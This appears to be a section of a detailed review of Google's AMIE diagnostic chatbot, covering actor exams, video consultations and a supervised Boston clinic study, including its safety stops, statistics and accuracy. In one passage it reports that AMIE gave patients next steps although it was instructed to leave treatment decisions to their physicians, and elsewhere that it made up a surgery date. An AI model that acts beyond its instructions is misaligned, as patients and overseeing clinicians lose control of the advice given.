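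The exam with actors had 105 cases and 19 primary care physicians from India and Canada. The skin photographs and ECGs came from public collections, and the exam laboratories made up the clinical documents, such as laboratory reports. The researchers chose cases in which neither the picture nor the history alone was enough for a confident diagnosis. For half of the ECG and document cases, they photographed a computer screen with a smartphone to imitate the poor images patients often send. Three specialists rated each consultation.

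The specialists rated AMIE higher on seven of nine scales for handling images and documents, and on 29 of 32 other scales. AMIE's differential diagnoses were also more accurate overall. But when Saab and colleagues separated the cases by type, AMIE's lead in accuracy was statistically significant only for clinical documents, which are largely text, and not for skin photographs or ECGs. The researchers suggest that these groups may have been too small, which is plausible, but the exam still did not establish that AMIE diagnoses better than physicians when the key evidence is a picture. Poor image quality lowered the physicians' accuracy more than AMIE's.

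The actors uploaded prepared files when AMIE or the physician asked for them, so the exam could not show whether patients can take usable pictures themselves, for example of a mole on their own back. The case writers also made up histories to fit existing images, and these may not have matched what had happened to the people in them. These results come from the May 2025 preprint, and *Nature Medicine* published the study in 2026.

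### Leaving the advice to a physician

In the earlier exams, AMIE told patients directly what might be wrong and what to do about it. In ordinary care, a licensed clinician takes responsibility for such advice. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) describes a version that takes a patient's history but gives no advice specific to that patient. For example, it could ask a woman with a cough about her new blood pressure tablet, but if she asked whether the tablet was causing the cough, a physician would have to answer.

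After the chat, AMIE passes a summary, possible diagnoses and a proposed plan to a primary care physician. The physician reviews them on a specially designed screen, makes the decision and remains accountable for it. The patient and the physician do not need to be available at the same time. In Boston, by contrast, a physician watched every chat as it happened.

The researchers tested this arrangement on 60 cases with patient actors. They compared AMIE with a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants and a group of primary care physicians, all taking histories under the same ban on individual advice. A primary care physician then reviewed each case, including AMIE's. AMIE did better than both groups at taking the history, summarizing the case and proposing diagnoses and plans, and the decisions after review were also better for its cases. Physicians spent less time reviewing AMIE's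 cases than whole consultations had taken in earlier work, although the comparison is approximate because it uses separate studies.

The rules suited AMIE better than the clinicians, who normally explain and advise as they go. The researchers acknowledge that the setup does not reproduce existing practice and probably underestimates what clinicians can do. The exam results support this way of dividing the work between AMIE and a physician, but are weak evidence that AMIE takes better histories than a nurse practitioner working normally.

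Physician review after the chat also has limits as a safeguard. The physician can stop a bad plan from reaching the patient, but cannot step in while the patient is describing an emergency. If AMIE never asks about a new medicine, the summary may give the physician no reason to suspect that one was left out.

### Consultations by live video

Physicians had to type in the earlier exams, and Nagda and colleagues accept that this may have led to underestimates of the physicians' performance. In the exam that Nagda and colleagues published in August 2026, physicians could see and hear the patient.

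Video is also harder for AMIE, because a spoken conversation needs quick replies and leaves little time to reason or study the picture. An earlier Google system carried out these tasks one after another and took an average of 21.4 seconds to reply. The new version takes 2.6 seconds because three programs work at the same time:

- The Talker speaks with the patient. To save time, it looks at only the last five seconds of video before replying.
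- The Planner keeps the patient summary, differential diagnosis and plan, with a list of things to do next, such as asking when a pain started or having the patient move a shoulder. It updates them at most once every ten seconds.
- The Perception agent studies a longer stretch of video and sound and records anything of medical interest. If the patient coughs at the start of the call, the cough stays on record for later.

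The exam had 100 cases and 15 professional patient actors. For each case, the researchers compared AMIE by video, AMIE by text and a physician by video. The physicians were ten American primary care doctors, and 20 others rated the consultations. This avoided the earlier problem of specialists judging generalists. Each case had its own 20-point checklist, and every medical category included some cases with no disease.

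| | AMIE by video | Physicians by video |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis ranked first | 91% | 77% |
| Correct diagnosis in the first three | 98% | 90% |
| Checklist score, all items | 83% | 68% |
| Checklist score, history-taking | 86% | 78% |
| Checklist score, treatment planning | 79% | 67% |
| Checklist score, observation and examination | 74% | 47% |

All these differences are statistically significant except the one for the first three diagnoses. Consultations took about nine minutes on both sides, so AMIE did not get its higher scores by taking longer.

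The biggest gap was in observation and examination. AMIE consistently had patients press on their stomachs or move their joints, while the physicians often relied on questions. Nagda and colleagues suggest that the physicians were following habits from in-person care, where they would examine the patient themselves.

It is unclear how much these extra examinations would help a patient. AMIE scored lower on the checklists by text (75%) than by video, but its diagnoses in these cases were about as accurate. The researchers had not designed the cases to require more than text, and they call for more research on whether such examinations are worth the patient's time and effort.

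Palepu and Schaekermann (2026), in *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations*, describe the result as "expert-level performance". The experts were ten primary care physicians with an average of 4.5 years' experience after training. AMIE performed at least as well as they did on the exam's measures, but the study did not compare it with specialists.

The researchers also asked the physicians to turn their cameras off during the video calls, because AMIE has no face on screen. The actors could not see a physician nod or look concerned, which makes the ratings for warmth hard to interpret. They still favored the physicians for building rapport and partnership, though the difference was not statistically significant. They preferred AMIE for assessing and explaining their condition. The actors could probably tell AMIE from the physicians, because its synthetic voice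 was recognizably different from a human one.

AMIE recognized visual signs much less reliably than its exam scores imply. In separate automated tests with short clips, it scored 3% on nystagmus, an involuntary flickering of the eyes, 24% on tremor, and 29% on reading a patient's mood and expression. During one exam consultation, a patient moved the left knee instead of the right and AMIE did not notice. It also cannot interrupt a patient who is doing a movement incorrectly, because it replies only after the patient has spoken and fallen silent. Evaluators noted that it sometimes failed to give advice about warning signs.

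The exam covered only signs that actors can perform, so it left out skin diseases. Older actors were hard to recruit, and older people are less likely to be comfortable with video calls. Nagda and colleagues say an essential next step is to test AMIE with older patients who have several illnesses or problems with their sight, hearing or memory.

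## How the Boston clinic study was run

The Boston team had to recruit people who had just booked an appointment about a new complaint, whereas Google's researchers could hire as many patients as they needed for the exams. Each chat had to take place in the few days before the patient saw a clinician. Brodeur and colleagues described the procedure in their March 2026 preprint. In the study, 114 people enrolled, and 98 completed both the chat and the appointment. The October *Lancet* version has the same main participant counts as the preprint, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026).

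### One patient's route through the study

In the summer of 2025, the study was recruiting patients who had booked urgent care visits at the clinic, meaning prompt visits to a primary care provider (PCP) about a new problem that was not an emergency. The research team checked each patient's medical record to see whether they qualified, then asked for their consent by phone. Patients who agreed received an online consent form and a time for their chat with AMIE, no more than five days before the appointment. They also filled in a survey about themselves, their confidence with medical forms and technology, and their attitude to AI.

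Patients needed a laptop or desktop computer for the chat. They logged in to AMIE's web page with a username and password created for the study, joined a secure video call and shared their screens. A supervising physician on the call read every message as it appeared. The physician's camera and microphone were off, but the patients knew that someone was watching.

After the chat, the physician spoke to the patient. MedPath's *AMIE's Clinical Conversational Abilities in an Urgent Care Setting*, a copy of the study's entry in the US trial registry, describes this debrief as the time to correct any errors or made-up statements. The patient then filled in a second survey, which covered the quality of the conversation and repeated the questions about AI.

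The PCP was supposed to read the transcript and a summary before the visit. AMIE was not connected to the clinic's electronic records, so research staff had to store the files securely and email them, and sometimes they arrived too late. PCPs returned surveys for 60 of the 98 visits, and in 16 of these they reported that they had not had a chance to look at the material. That leaves only 44 visits in which the PCP is known to have been able to use AMIE's interview. For the 38 visits without a survey, nobody recorded whether the PCP had read the material.

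The appointment went ahead as usual, in person or remotely, and the patient filled in a third survey afterward. Eight weeks later, three internists (specialists in adult medicine) reviewed the patient's record, including any later test results, scans and specialists' notes. They settled on a final diagnosis without seeing AMIE's suggestions. Eight weeks would probably be long enough to see whether the cough had cleared up after a change of tablet.

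The team also interviewed 20 of the patients. It first held the interviews after the appointment, but so many people dropped out that it moved the interviews to just after the chat. Patients interviewed then could describe AMIE, but couldn't yet say whether it had helped with the visit.

### What AMIE had to work with

AMIE used its running notes to choose its questions. In the cough case, a lingering viral cough might be first in the notes' list of possible causes. The notes might also show that AMIE didn't yet know what medicines the patient took, so it would ask her. Once she mentioned the new blood pressure tablet, a side effect would move up the list, and AMIE might ask whether the cough had started before or after she began taking the tablet.

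Everything in the notes came from what the patient typed. AMIE could not open her medical record, listen to her chest or hear how she sounded. Her PCP could do all of this and also read AMIE's interview, which gave the PCP a large advantage in any comparison of their diagnoses.

The researchers kept AMIE's management plan from both the patient and the PCP, and AMIE was instructed to leave treatment decisions to the PCP. But Hits Radio reports that in some chats AMIE also gave patients next steps to discuss at their appointments. The woman with the cough, for example, might have learned that a chest X-ray was worth asking about without seeing the full plan.

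Because the researchers withheld AMIE's plan, PCPs could not copy it, and their plans could be compared with AMIE's. The PCPs' diagnoses were less independent, since anyone who read the transcript had seen AMIE's list. The researchers also withheld the reasoning that AMIE generated between messages, mainly because it was too long for a PCP to read before a visit.

### Two models in one study

After 50 chats, the team switched from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Flash because a shortage of computing power was slowing replies. The switch solved the problem, and Brodeur and colleagues write that they expected only a minimal loss of performance.

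That was expected but not measured. Flash did well in the simulations by Liévin and colleagues, but those results are little help here because Flash was compared with an AMIE built on an older model.

The study's overall results therefore combine two systems in roughly equal parts. If Pro and Flash were equally good at this task, combining them doesn't distort the results. But if, for example, Pro found the right diagnosis in 80% of cases and Flash in 70%, the combined figure would be about 75%, and a clinic that planned to use Flash would expect too much of it.

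Splitting the results by model would not show whether the change of model affected them. With about 50 patients on each model, a true gap of ten percentage points would usually be too small to distinguish from chance. The first 50 patients got one model and the rest got the other, so a difference could also come from the time of year or from staff getting better at running the sessions.

The switch matters more for any figure that readers might take as the accuracy of "AMIE" than for whether a clinic can run these interviews at all. A feasibility study should turn up problems like running out of computing power, and the team fixed this one and carried on.

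### Supervision and the pilot

Seven physicians shared the job of watching the chats. The researchers had set four criteria in advance for a safety stop:

1. The physician had an immediate concern that the patient might harm themselves or someone else.
2. The patient showed significant emotional distress related to the chat.
3. The physician saw a potential for clinical harm in the conversation.
4. The patient asked to end the session.

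The third criterion was the broadest and depended most on the physician's judgment. If a mistake by AMIE didn't seem dangerous, the physician could let the chat continue and correct the mistake then or in the debrief.

None of the 100 completed chats led to a safety stop, but the physicians sometimes added to what AMIE had told the patient. The preprint reports remarks by the physician in three chats. The later *Lancet* version, according to Hits Radio, reports five chats in which the physician added clinical information, and this is the figure to use.

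The study began with a pilot of ten patients and five attending physicians (doctors who have completed their training). The team then paused recruitment, as planned, while hospital staff reviewed all the data, including the transcripts, to check that the supervision was working. The review led to no changes to the protocol. Because the pilot took place before the change of model, the review covered only conversations with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

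### What the researchers registered in advance

Google Research describes the study as pre-registered and approved by an institutional review board, a committee that checks the ethics of research on people. Pre-registration lets readers check whether researchers changed their questions after seeing the results. According to the registry dates in Syfrah (2025), the team submitted its entry on March 9, 2025, and started the study on April 2. The entry became public on April 4.

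The main registered outcomes were the number of chats stopped for each of the four reasons, conversation quality on three published scales, and surveys of patients and PCPs. Interviews, diagnostic accuracy and the quality of management plans were secondary outcomes. The preprint keeps this division, so comparing AMIE with the PCPs was not the study's main purpose.

Some details differ between MedPath's copy of the registration and the preprint:

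| | Registration | Preprint |
|---|---|---|
| Review of patients' records | Four weeks after the visit | Eight weeks after the visit |
| End of recruitment | At 100 to 200 patients, once the range of diagnoses stopped growing | Once 100 patients had completed a chat |
| Scoring of management plans | A published scale for management reasoning | Blinded ratings of quality, safety, cost and practicality |
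| Interviews with PCPs | All those taking part | The ten with the most patients |
| AMIE's diagnoses | Not shared with patients or PCPs | Included in the chat and transcript |

Most of these differences are minor, and the longer wait before reviewing records probably improved the study by giving test results more time to arrive. The last difference is more important, because a chatbot that tells patients what might be wrong with them can alarm or mislead them in ways that one limited to asking questions cannot. The registration's wording may refer only to the formal lists that the researchers kept for grading, but it suggests a more cautious study than the one the patients took part in.

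The registration also sets no threshold for success. Its description lists recruitment as the primary endpoint, with a target of 100 to 200 patients, but does not specify how many safety stops or unfinished chats would have counted as failure. Readers therefore have to judge for themselves whether the results show that the interviews were feasible.

Another copy of the entry, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *AMIE's Clinical Conversational Abilities in an Urgent Care Setting*, classifies the study as observational. Observational studies usually follow people without assigning them a treatment. "Single-arm study" is more accurate here because the researchers gave every participant a chat with AMIE.

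### Google's part in the study

Beth Israel Deaconess was the registered sponsor, responsible for the study, but Alphabet paid for it. Several authors work for Alphabet and may own its stock. Google supplied AMIE and analyzed the transcripts. Before the analysis, hospital staff removed names and other identifying details by hand, and a member of the study team checked the transcripts again.

Adam Rodman, a physician at the hospital, was a visiting researcher at Google for part of the study. He was also one of the three internists who settled the final diagnoses, and one of the two who then judged whether AMIE's lists contained them. The panel did not see AMIE's output while deciding on the diagnoses, which helps protect that step from bias. The second step was more open to bias because the two physicians knew they were grading AMIE and had to decide whether a suggestion was close enough to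 count. They worked separately before resolving their disagreements.

A larger group of eight internists scored the conversations and plans. Some had also supervised chats, but none scored a conversation they had watched live. None of this suggests that the results are wrong, but no team without ties to Google has repeated them yet.

### From 1,452 visits to 98 patients

The clinic scheduled 1,452 urgent care visits during the study period. The table shows how many patients reached each stage.

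| Stage | Number | Share of all urgent care visits |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent care visits scheduled | 1,452 | 100% |
| Patients who agreed by phone | 140 | 9.6% |
| Patients who signed the form and began a chat | 114 | 7.9% |
| Patients who completed the chat | 100 | 6.9% |
| Patients who also had their appointment, and whose data the researchers analyzed | 98 | 6.7% |

Brodeur and colleagues write that approximately 10% of urgent care visits were "enrolled in the study". That matches the 140 people who agreed by phone, out of 1,452 visits, but the results come from 98 people, or 6.7%. Neither percentage is the share of invited patients who accepted, because the 1,452 visits include some that the eligibility rules would have excluded, and one person can make several visits.

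The study lost 26 people between the phone call and the chat. Twenty never completed the online consent form, and six completed it but missed the chat.

Another 14 people began a session but did not complete it as planned. Seven had technical problems on their end or departed from the study's procedure, and five ran into system failures. The other two were the people whose real concerns, one about pregnancy and one about mental health, made them ineligible.

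The paper reports a completion rate of 87.7%, or 100 of the 114 people who began a chat. This is a fair measure of whether people could finish a chat once they had started. The better figure for a clinic that wants to know how many willing patients would end up with a usable interview and a visit is 98 of 140, or 70%.

The final two patients were lost from the study after the chat. One had a remote appointment but was outside Massachusetts at the time, and state law did not allow the visit to go ahead. The other's symptoms had cleared up. Both later saw their PCP, and their records showed no harm from the missed appointment.

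Seventy-seven PCPs agreed to take part: 11 attending physicians, 61 residents (doctors in training) and five nurse practitioners. Not all of them had a patient in the study. Attending physicians were due to see 62 of the 100 patients, residents 26 and nurse practitioners 12, so the later comparison with AMIE was mostly with experienced doctors.

### Technical barriers

The supervision arrangements caused much of the difficulty. Patients had to enter an unfamiliar username and password, allow the video software to use their microphone, and share their screen. Many needed considerable help, and the supervising physicians sometimes had to talk them through the setup. Once the chat was running, most patients needed little help.

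Brodeur and colleagues estimate that roughly 7% of enrolled patients could not finish because of device problems. They think this understates the barrier, because they had already turned away people without a suitable computer. A phone was not enough, since the physician had to be able to see the patient's screen.

If a clinic gave up this kind of supervision, patients could use their phones, and more people could probably take part. But the safety results come from chats that a physician was watching, with patients who could manage the technology this required, so a simpler version would need its own safety test.

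### Who the study left out

Participants had to be adults whose medical records listed English as a primary language. The study excluded people who needed emergency care or were coming about a pregnancy or a mental health complaint. It also excluded visits to register with a new PCP or to follow up on an existing problem.

These rules were reasonable for a first study, but they excluded some of the patients who would test a chatbot hardest. In the replayed exam by Tu and colleagues, AMIE's accuracy fell furthest with simulated patients who had poor English. The Boston study could not show whether newer models still have this problem, because it was largely limited to people comfortable in English. AMIE also did not send anyone in the study to an emergency room, so its ability to recognize a real emergency remains untested.

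Older people could take part, but relatively few did. People over 60 made more than half of the clinic's urgent care visits during the study. Only 39% of the 98 participants gave their age as 50 or older, and that share would still be less than half if it included everyone who did not state an age. The supervising physicians noticed that chats with older patients often took a long time because the patients typed slowly, took many medicines or had complicated medical histories. The study therefore probably had fewer long and difficult interviews than the clinic would see if every patient used AMIE.

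In other respects the participants were closer to the clinic's usual patients. Women made up 68% of the group, compared with 74% of all urgent care visits, and 49% of participants were white, compared with 52% of visits. About a quarter were Black. Participants varied in how often they used chatbots, with 38% using them less than once a month or never, and about as many using them several times a week. Only 24% had used one for their own health.

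Slightly more than half of the participants said they were extremely confident about filling in medical forms without help. The rest were less confident, but all of them had been willing to sign up for a supervised computer session while waiting to see a doctor. The results leave out people who found that too difficult or too much trouble, and who might have had the most trouble with AMIE.

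## What zero safety stops shows

The Boston study's main safety result was that the supervising physicians did not stop any of the 100 completed chats on safety grounds. Brodeur and colleagues report that the physicians did not stop any of the 14 unfinished sessions on those grounds either.

The physicians' remarks show that AMIE made at least one mistake, even though there were zero safety stops. The evidence on harm to patients is mostly reassuring but has large gaps. Nobody tested AMIE without a physician watching, so the absence of safety stops doesn't show that it would be safe unsupervised.

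### What the physicians corrected or added

The preprint lists three remarks that supervising physicians made to patients, either during a chat or at the end of it:

- AMIE had described a patient's operation as being in the future when it had already taken place, and the physician corrected this.
- A physician asked more about a patient's symptoms to rule out a possible emergency, which the patient did not have.
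- A physician clarified when a patient should seek emergency care.

The mistake about the operation may have come from the model's training data, which ended in January 2025, before the study began. The software may have treated a date later that year as being in the future. Such a mistake can matter because a fever a week after an operation may be a sign of infection.

The other two remarks both concerned emergencies, where an omission can do the most harm. They don't necessarily point to mistakes, since a careful physician might add something to a colleague's interview too. But without the supervising physician, these patients might have had to wait up to five days, until their appointments, to hear the same thing.

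Reports of the *Lancet* version give higher numbers. According to Hits Radio, AMIE made something up in one chat, and physicians added clinical information in five. Live Well News writes that physicians corrected or added to "as many as six" chats.

These figures are compatible with the preprint's. The wrong surgery date is probably the made-up statement, and the two remarks about emergencies are probably among the five additions. Neither outlet explains why the *Lancet* version has three more additions than the preprint. Six chats needed a correction or addition if the made-up statement was in a separate chat from the additions, and five if it was not. If the total is six, the true share could be from about 2% to 13%, because 100 chats is a small sample.

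Omissions are harder to notice than false statements. Other physicians who later scored the transcripts rated AMIE's questions about past illnesses as inadequate in two cases, about family history in four, and about medicines in one, but none of these gaps led to a stop.

### A possible cancer diagnosis

One PCP later rated a chat "somewhat harmful", the only such rating Brodeur and colleagues found in the PCPs' surveys. This is almost certainly the chat described by Hits Radio, which reports that AMIE made a patient anxious by listing cancer as a possible diagnosis.

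The chat went ahead even though significant emotional distress was one of the reasons for stopping. The supervising physician may have thought the distress too mild to stop the chat, or the patient may have become more worried afterward. The count of safety stops therefore leaves out the study's clearest report of harm.

The rating doesn't show that AMIE was wrong to suggest cancer. A careful physician may well keep lung cancer on the list of possible causes for a smoker's three-week cough. But the physician can choose when to mention it and explain how likely it is, whereas a patient using AMIE could read the word "cancer" days before seeing anyone about it. In interviews after the study, supervising physicians were concerned that AMIE might reinforce health anxiety and that its lists were broad in complex cases.

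The PCPs who had seen AMIE's material before the visit rated the chat as follows:

| PCP's rating | Number of visits |
|---|---|
| Harmless | 25 |
| Somewhat harmless | 5 |
| Neutral | 13 |
| Somewhat harmful | 1 |
| Very harmful | 0 |

The ratings are reassuring for the 44 visits they cover, but the other 54 have no usable rating. One of the 44 visits received a harmful rating, so the true share of such visits could be as high as about 12%, even if the unrated visits were no different from the rated ones.

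These ratings also came too early to capture slower harms, such as a patient putting off treatment because AMIE's list was reassuring. The review of patients' records eight weeks later might have revealed such cases, but its purpose was to settle the final diagnosis. Brodeur and colleagues describe checking the records for harm only for the two patients who missed their appointments.

### What 100 chats can rule out

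Even with perfect supervision, 100 chats without a stop would not show that the true rate of stops is zero. If 3% of chats with patients like these led to a stop, there would still be about a 5% chance (0.97^100) of seeing none in 100 chats.

If the true rate were higher than 3%, 100 chats without a stop would be even less likely. By the usual statistical convention, 3% is the 95% upper bound, the highest rate reasonably consistent with the result. A shortcut called the rule of three, which puts the upper bound at about 3 divided by *n* after *n* chats without an event, gives almost the same answer.

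The true rate of stops could be far below 3%, but a study of this size could not show that. The 3% figure is not an estimate of how often stops would happen. The table gives the calculation for several possible rates.

| True rate of an event | Chance of seeing none in 100 chats | Event-free chats needed to rule out this rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 0.6% | 59 |
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 2,995 |
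| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 29,956 |

A fault that caused a stop in one chat in 20 would almost certainly have shown up in Boston, but a study of this size would miss a harm that occurs once in 1,000 chats about nine times out of ten. Ruling out a rate that high would take about 3,000 chats with no cases, or about 4,700 with one. At the Boston study's pace of 100 chats in eight months, collecting 3,000 would take 20 years.

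The criteria for a safety stop covered both patients asking to finish early and chats with a potential for serious harm, so whether a 3% rate would be acceptable depends on the reason for the stops. If a chat had come before each of the clinic's 1,452 urgent care visits during the study, a 3% rate would have meant about 44 stops. That would not matter much if the patients had asked to finish early, but it would be alarming if all the chats had a potential for serious harm.

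The upper bound rises to about 6% for a clinic that plans to use only one of the two models, because each model handled only about half of the 100 chats. The calculation assumes that the physicians noticed every event that should have led to a stop. If they noticed only half, the upper bound for all 100 chats would double to about 6%. Only one physician watched each chat, so the study cannot show how often a second physician would have decided differently.

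Brodeur and colleagues consider 100 patients enough to measure safety and feasibility. They chose the number to suit the clinic's patient volume and to allow comparison with the earlier tests with actors. The sample was a sensible size for finding common problems, but too small to show that serious harm is rare.

### What made a stop less likely

These calculations apply only to chats held under similar conditions, and several features of the study made a stop less likely. The study excluded people who needed emergency care, for whom bad advice could be most dangerous. Brodeur and colleagues say that AMIE has been trained to recommend emergency care when necessary, but they acknowledge that its ability to do this safely with real patients "remains unstudied".

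Research on another chatbot suggests that this ability needs its own test. In a *Nature Medicine* study reported by Pulse, a British news site for health professionals, OpenAI's ChatGPT Health correctly identified non-urgent cases only 35% of the time. Azeem Majeed, a professor of primary care at Imperial College London, said such tools might falsely reassure people and were not yet reliable enough to guide decisions about when to seek urgent care. OpenAI responded that the study did not reflect how people typically use the product. ChatGPT Health is a different system, so its results do not predict AMIE's.

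The Boston patients also knew that a physician was watching, and people often behave differently when they know they are being observed (the Hawthorne effect). Brodeur and colleagues think this probably made patients less likely to challenge AMIE with things they had found on the internet. Other research has shown that such challenges can make a language model's answers less safe. The study provides little evidence about how AMIE would respond to a patient at home who pastes in an article claiming that a new blood pressure tablet is dangerous, then asks whether to stop taking it.

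Finally, the physician's debrief straight after each chat let patients clear up misunderstandings before acting on them. The debrief may also have reduced the number of stops, because a physician who can correct something a few minutes later has less reason to interrupt.

Nearly all the patients then saw a PCP within five days. AMIE's good advice, the physician's debrief or the appointment may have prevented harm, and the study cannot separate their effects.

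### The dispute over supervised safety

Brodeur and colleagues defend the close supervision as "rigorous and conservative". In some earlier studies with real patients, chatbots only collected information, whereas AMIE also told patients what might be wrong with them. The researchers made the stop criteria broad so that many kinds of problem would meet them.

They also point to low rates of intervention in studies of two other chatbots, Mo and Therabot. The health company Alan runs Mo and has a physician rate each reply within 15 minutes. Therabot is a mental health chatbot whose developers monitor all its responses. These results make the Boston finding more plausible, but people were also checking those chatbots.

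Watching every chat made sense for a first study, because nobody knew how patients would react to AMIE's suggestions. But it limits what the researchers can claim, and in the preprint they sometimes claim more than the study supports. They write in one passage that the study "establishes" that this use of conversational AI is "safe and feasible", without mentioning supervision. In another, they write that conversational AI can be safe for patients with "most urgent care complaints", which is a broad claim to base on 100 patients at one clinic. Their conclusion in the preprint is more careful and ties the result to live human oversight. In the *Lancet* version, they state that the evidence does not yet support autonomous use.

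Victoria Tzortziou Brown, president of the Royal College of GPs, the professional body for British family doctors, welcomed the research but stressed that a doctor closely supervised every chat and spoke to the patient afterward. Hits Radio quotes her as saying the study therefore "cannot tell us how safe or effective this approach would be" without that oversight.

She is right about what happens to patients, since nobody in the study had to rely on AMIE alone. But the chats provide some evidence about what AMIE would tell patients without supervision. The physicians mostly watched, and in at least 94 of the 100 chats they reported nothing to correct or add. AMIE would probably have replied similarly in those chats with nobody watching, as long as the patients had typed the same things.

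The study cannot show what patients would have done with AMIE's suggestions if no physician had spoken to them afterward. Brodeur and colleagues cite research showing that patients do not always recognize inadequate medical advice, and conclude that patients cannot be expected to do the supervising themselves. For example, if AMIE had failed to mention when to go to an emergency room, a patient might not have noticed the omission.

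## How AMIE's diagnoses and plans compared with the clinicians'

The supervising physicians watched for danger but did not grade AMIE's medical reasoning, which Brodeur and colleagues assessed separately. They checked whether each patient's final diagnosis was on AMIE's list of possible diagnoses, and had blinded physicians compare AMIE's diagnoses and plans with the PCPs'.

AMIE's list of possible diagnoses contained the final diagnosis in 88 of 98 cases. The graders' ratings showed no significant difference between AMIE's and the PCPs' work in the quality of the diagnoses or in the appropriateness and safety of the plans, but the PCPs' plans were rated more practical and more cost-effective. AMIE had done better than physicians in the exams with actors, but it did not do better in the clinic.

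### How often the right diagnosis was on the list

Two of the three internists who had decided the final diagnoses compared each one with AMIE's list, using the 1-to-5 Bond/Graber scale. A list scored 5 if it included the actual diagnosis and 4 if it included something very close but not exact. Both scores counted as correct. If the woman's cough came from her blood pressure tablet, a list that included the tablet as the cause would score 5, and one with only "side effect of a medicine" might score 4.

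AMIE scored 5 in 80 cases, 4 in eight cases, 3 in another eight, and below 3 in two. The table's Wilson confidence intervals show the range of true accuracies that fit each result reasonably well.

| Where the final diagnosis appeared | Cases out of 98 | Share | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First on the list | 55 | 56% | 46–66% |
| In the first three | 73 | 74% | 65–82% |
| In the first seven | 88 | 90% | 82–94% |
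| Anywhere, exact matches only | 80 | 82% | 73–88% |

Counting entries beyond the seventh added no more correct cases.

AMIE's list of up to seven suggested diagnoses included the right one in 90% of cases, and its leading suggestion was right a little more than half the time. Campbell (2026), in *What AI Gets Right In Medicine Is Giving Patients Time To Talk*, wrote that the AI got the diagnosis right 90% of the time, which is true only of the full list. Yesil (2026), in *Google AMIE Passes Peer Review With Limits*, describes the figure correctly.

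These percentages also depend on what was wrong with the patients. Brodeur and colleagues used Gemini to sort diagnoses into standard categories, both for the study's cases and for all the clinic's new urgent care visits in the same months. Back and neck pain made up 12% of the study's cases but 5% of all visits, and skin problems made up 13% compared with 7%. The study had no metabolic or hormonal problems, which made up 6% of all visits. Only 8% of its cases fell into a leftover category of rare and complex codes, compared with about 20% of all visits. AMIE's accuracy across the clinic's full range of patients could therefore be different, and quite possibly lower.

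However, some of these cases were hard for a text-only chatbot. AMIE had to diagnose 13 patients' skin problems without seeing them.

### How reliable the final diagnoses were

A diagnostic test, such as a scan, a swab or a blood test, had confirmed the final diagnosis in 46 cases. The other 52 diagnoses were presumptive, meaning that they rested on a clinician's judgment without such a test. The published totals imply this breakdown:

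| What the final diagnosis rested on | Cases |
|---|---|
| The PCP's judgment alone | 35 |
| A specialist's judgment, without a test | 17 |
| A test, without a specialist | 32 |
| Both a test and a specialist | 14 |

Many urgent care complaints clear up before anyone investigates them. If the woman's cough had stopped after another week, her record might give "viral cough" as a presumptive diagnosis, and nobody would find out whether it was right. Brodeur and colleagues accept that such diagnoses are a less robust standard for grading.

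AMIE's accuracy was high in both groups and somewhat higher for the presumptive diagnoses, but the difference was not significant. The researchers had expected that AMIE might do worse when the PCP needed a series of tests to find the answer, because AMIE had none of those results. The groups were too small to determine whether it does. With 46 cases, the confidence interval around an accuracy of 89% would be about 77% to 95%.

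PCPs could read AMIE's list before the visit, so some of the diagnoses they recorded may have come partly from AMIE. This could be another reason for the higher accuracy on presumptive diagnoses, but it is an inference from the study's design. Brodeur and colleagues do not discuss it, and nobody measured it.

Suppose AMIE ranks a lingering viral cough first in its list of possible diagnoses. The PCP reads the list, finds nothing alarming and writes "post-viral cough" in the record. Eight weeks later the panel accepts that diagnosis, and AMIE is scored as correct. If a tablet the patient was taking actually caused the cough, AMIE and the PCP were both wrong, but the score would not show it. Hiding AMIE's list from the panel would not prevent this, because the list would already have influenced the record.

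Patients had seen the list and AMIE had encouraged them to discuss it at the visit, so it could also reach PCPs who had not opened the transcript. In interviews, supervising physicians warned about anchoring, the tendency to stick with the first explanation one hears. In 25 of the 44 surveys from PCPs who had read AMIE's material, the PCP said the chat had definitely or probably changed what they did during the visit. These changes may well have been improvements, and they may not have involved the diagnosis.

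The effect would be most likely in the 35 cases that relied on the PCP's judgment alone. If AMIE had led the PCP to a wrong diagnosis in five of these, and the right one was not on its list, its true accuracy would be 83 out of 98, or 85%. Mistakes in the records could also count against AMIE, if a PCP recorded a wrong diagnosis that AMIE had correctly left out.

The 46 cases confirmed by tests are better evidence, because a positive swab does not depend on what the PCP has read. But somebody has to think of a disease before testing for it, so an illness that both AMIE and the PCP overlooked might not have come to light within eight weeks.

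The study gives no accuracy percentage for the PCPs to compare with AMIE's 90%. Such a figure would have meant little, because in at least 35 cases the PCP would have been graded against their own opinion.

### What the graders preferred

The eight clinical evaluators who had scored AMIE's conversations also rated its diagnoses and plans and those of the PCPs. All eight were authors of the paper, and most worked at the same hospital as the PCPs. Three of them graded each case, and the results use the median of their ratings. The panel that settled the final diagnoses had found the PCPs' diagnoses and plans in the patients' records.

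The evaluators first graded each list and plan separately on five-point scales. The table shows how many of the 98 received one of the top two ratings.

| | AMIE | PCPs | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the differential diagnosis | 81 | 90 | 0.6 |
| Appropriateness of the plan | 81 | 92 | 0.1 |
| Safety of the plan | 91 | 93 | 1.0 |
| Practicality of the plan | 92 | 98 | 0.003 |
| Cost-effectiveness of the plan | 83 | 95 | 0.004 |

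The PCPs received more good ratings on every scale, but only the last two differences are statistically significant. The p-values come from a test on the full five-point ratings, not from the counts in the table.

The researchers also adjusted the p-values because testing five questions raised the chance of a significant result by luck. They used a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of questions, up to a maximum of 1. The published values appear to include it. If so, the two sets of safety ratings may have differed despite the p-value of 1.0. The p-value of 0.1 for appropriateness would have been about 0.02 without the correction, low enough to count as significant if it had been the only question, so the PCPs may well have written more appropriate plans.

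For diagnosis, too, the study found no significant difference, but AMIE could have been as good as the PCPs or noticeably worse. The share of cases with a well-rated differential diagnosis was 9 percentage points higher for the PCPs than for AMIE. A rough calculation that treats the two sets of ratings as separate samples gives a confidence interval from about zero to 18 points in the PCPs' favor.

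The researchers did not use a non-inferiority margin, which they would have needed to show that AMIE was at least nearly as good as the clinicians. The disease management study also lacked one. The researchers describe the two sides as having "similar overall quality", which is a reasonable description of the ratings, but Yesil is right that the study does not establish clinical equivalence.

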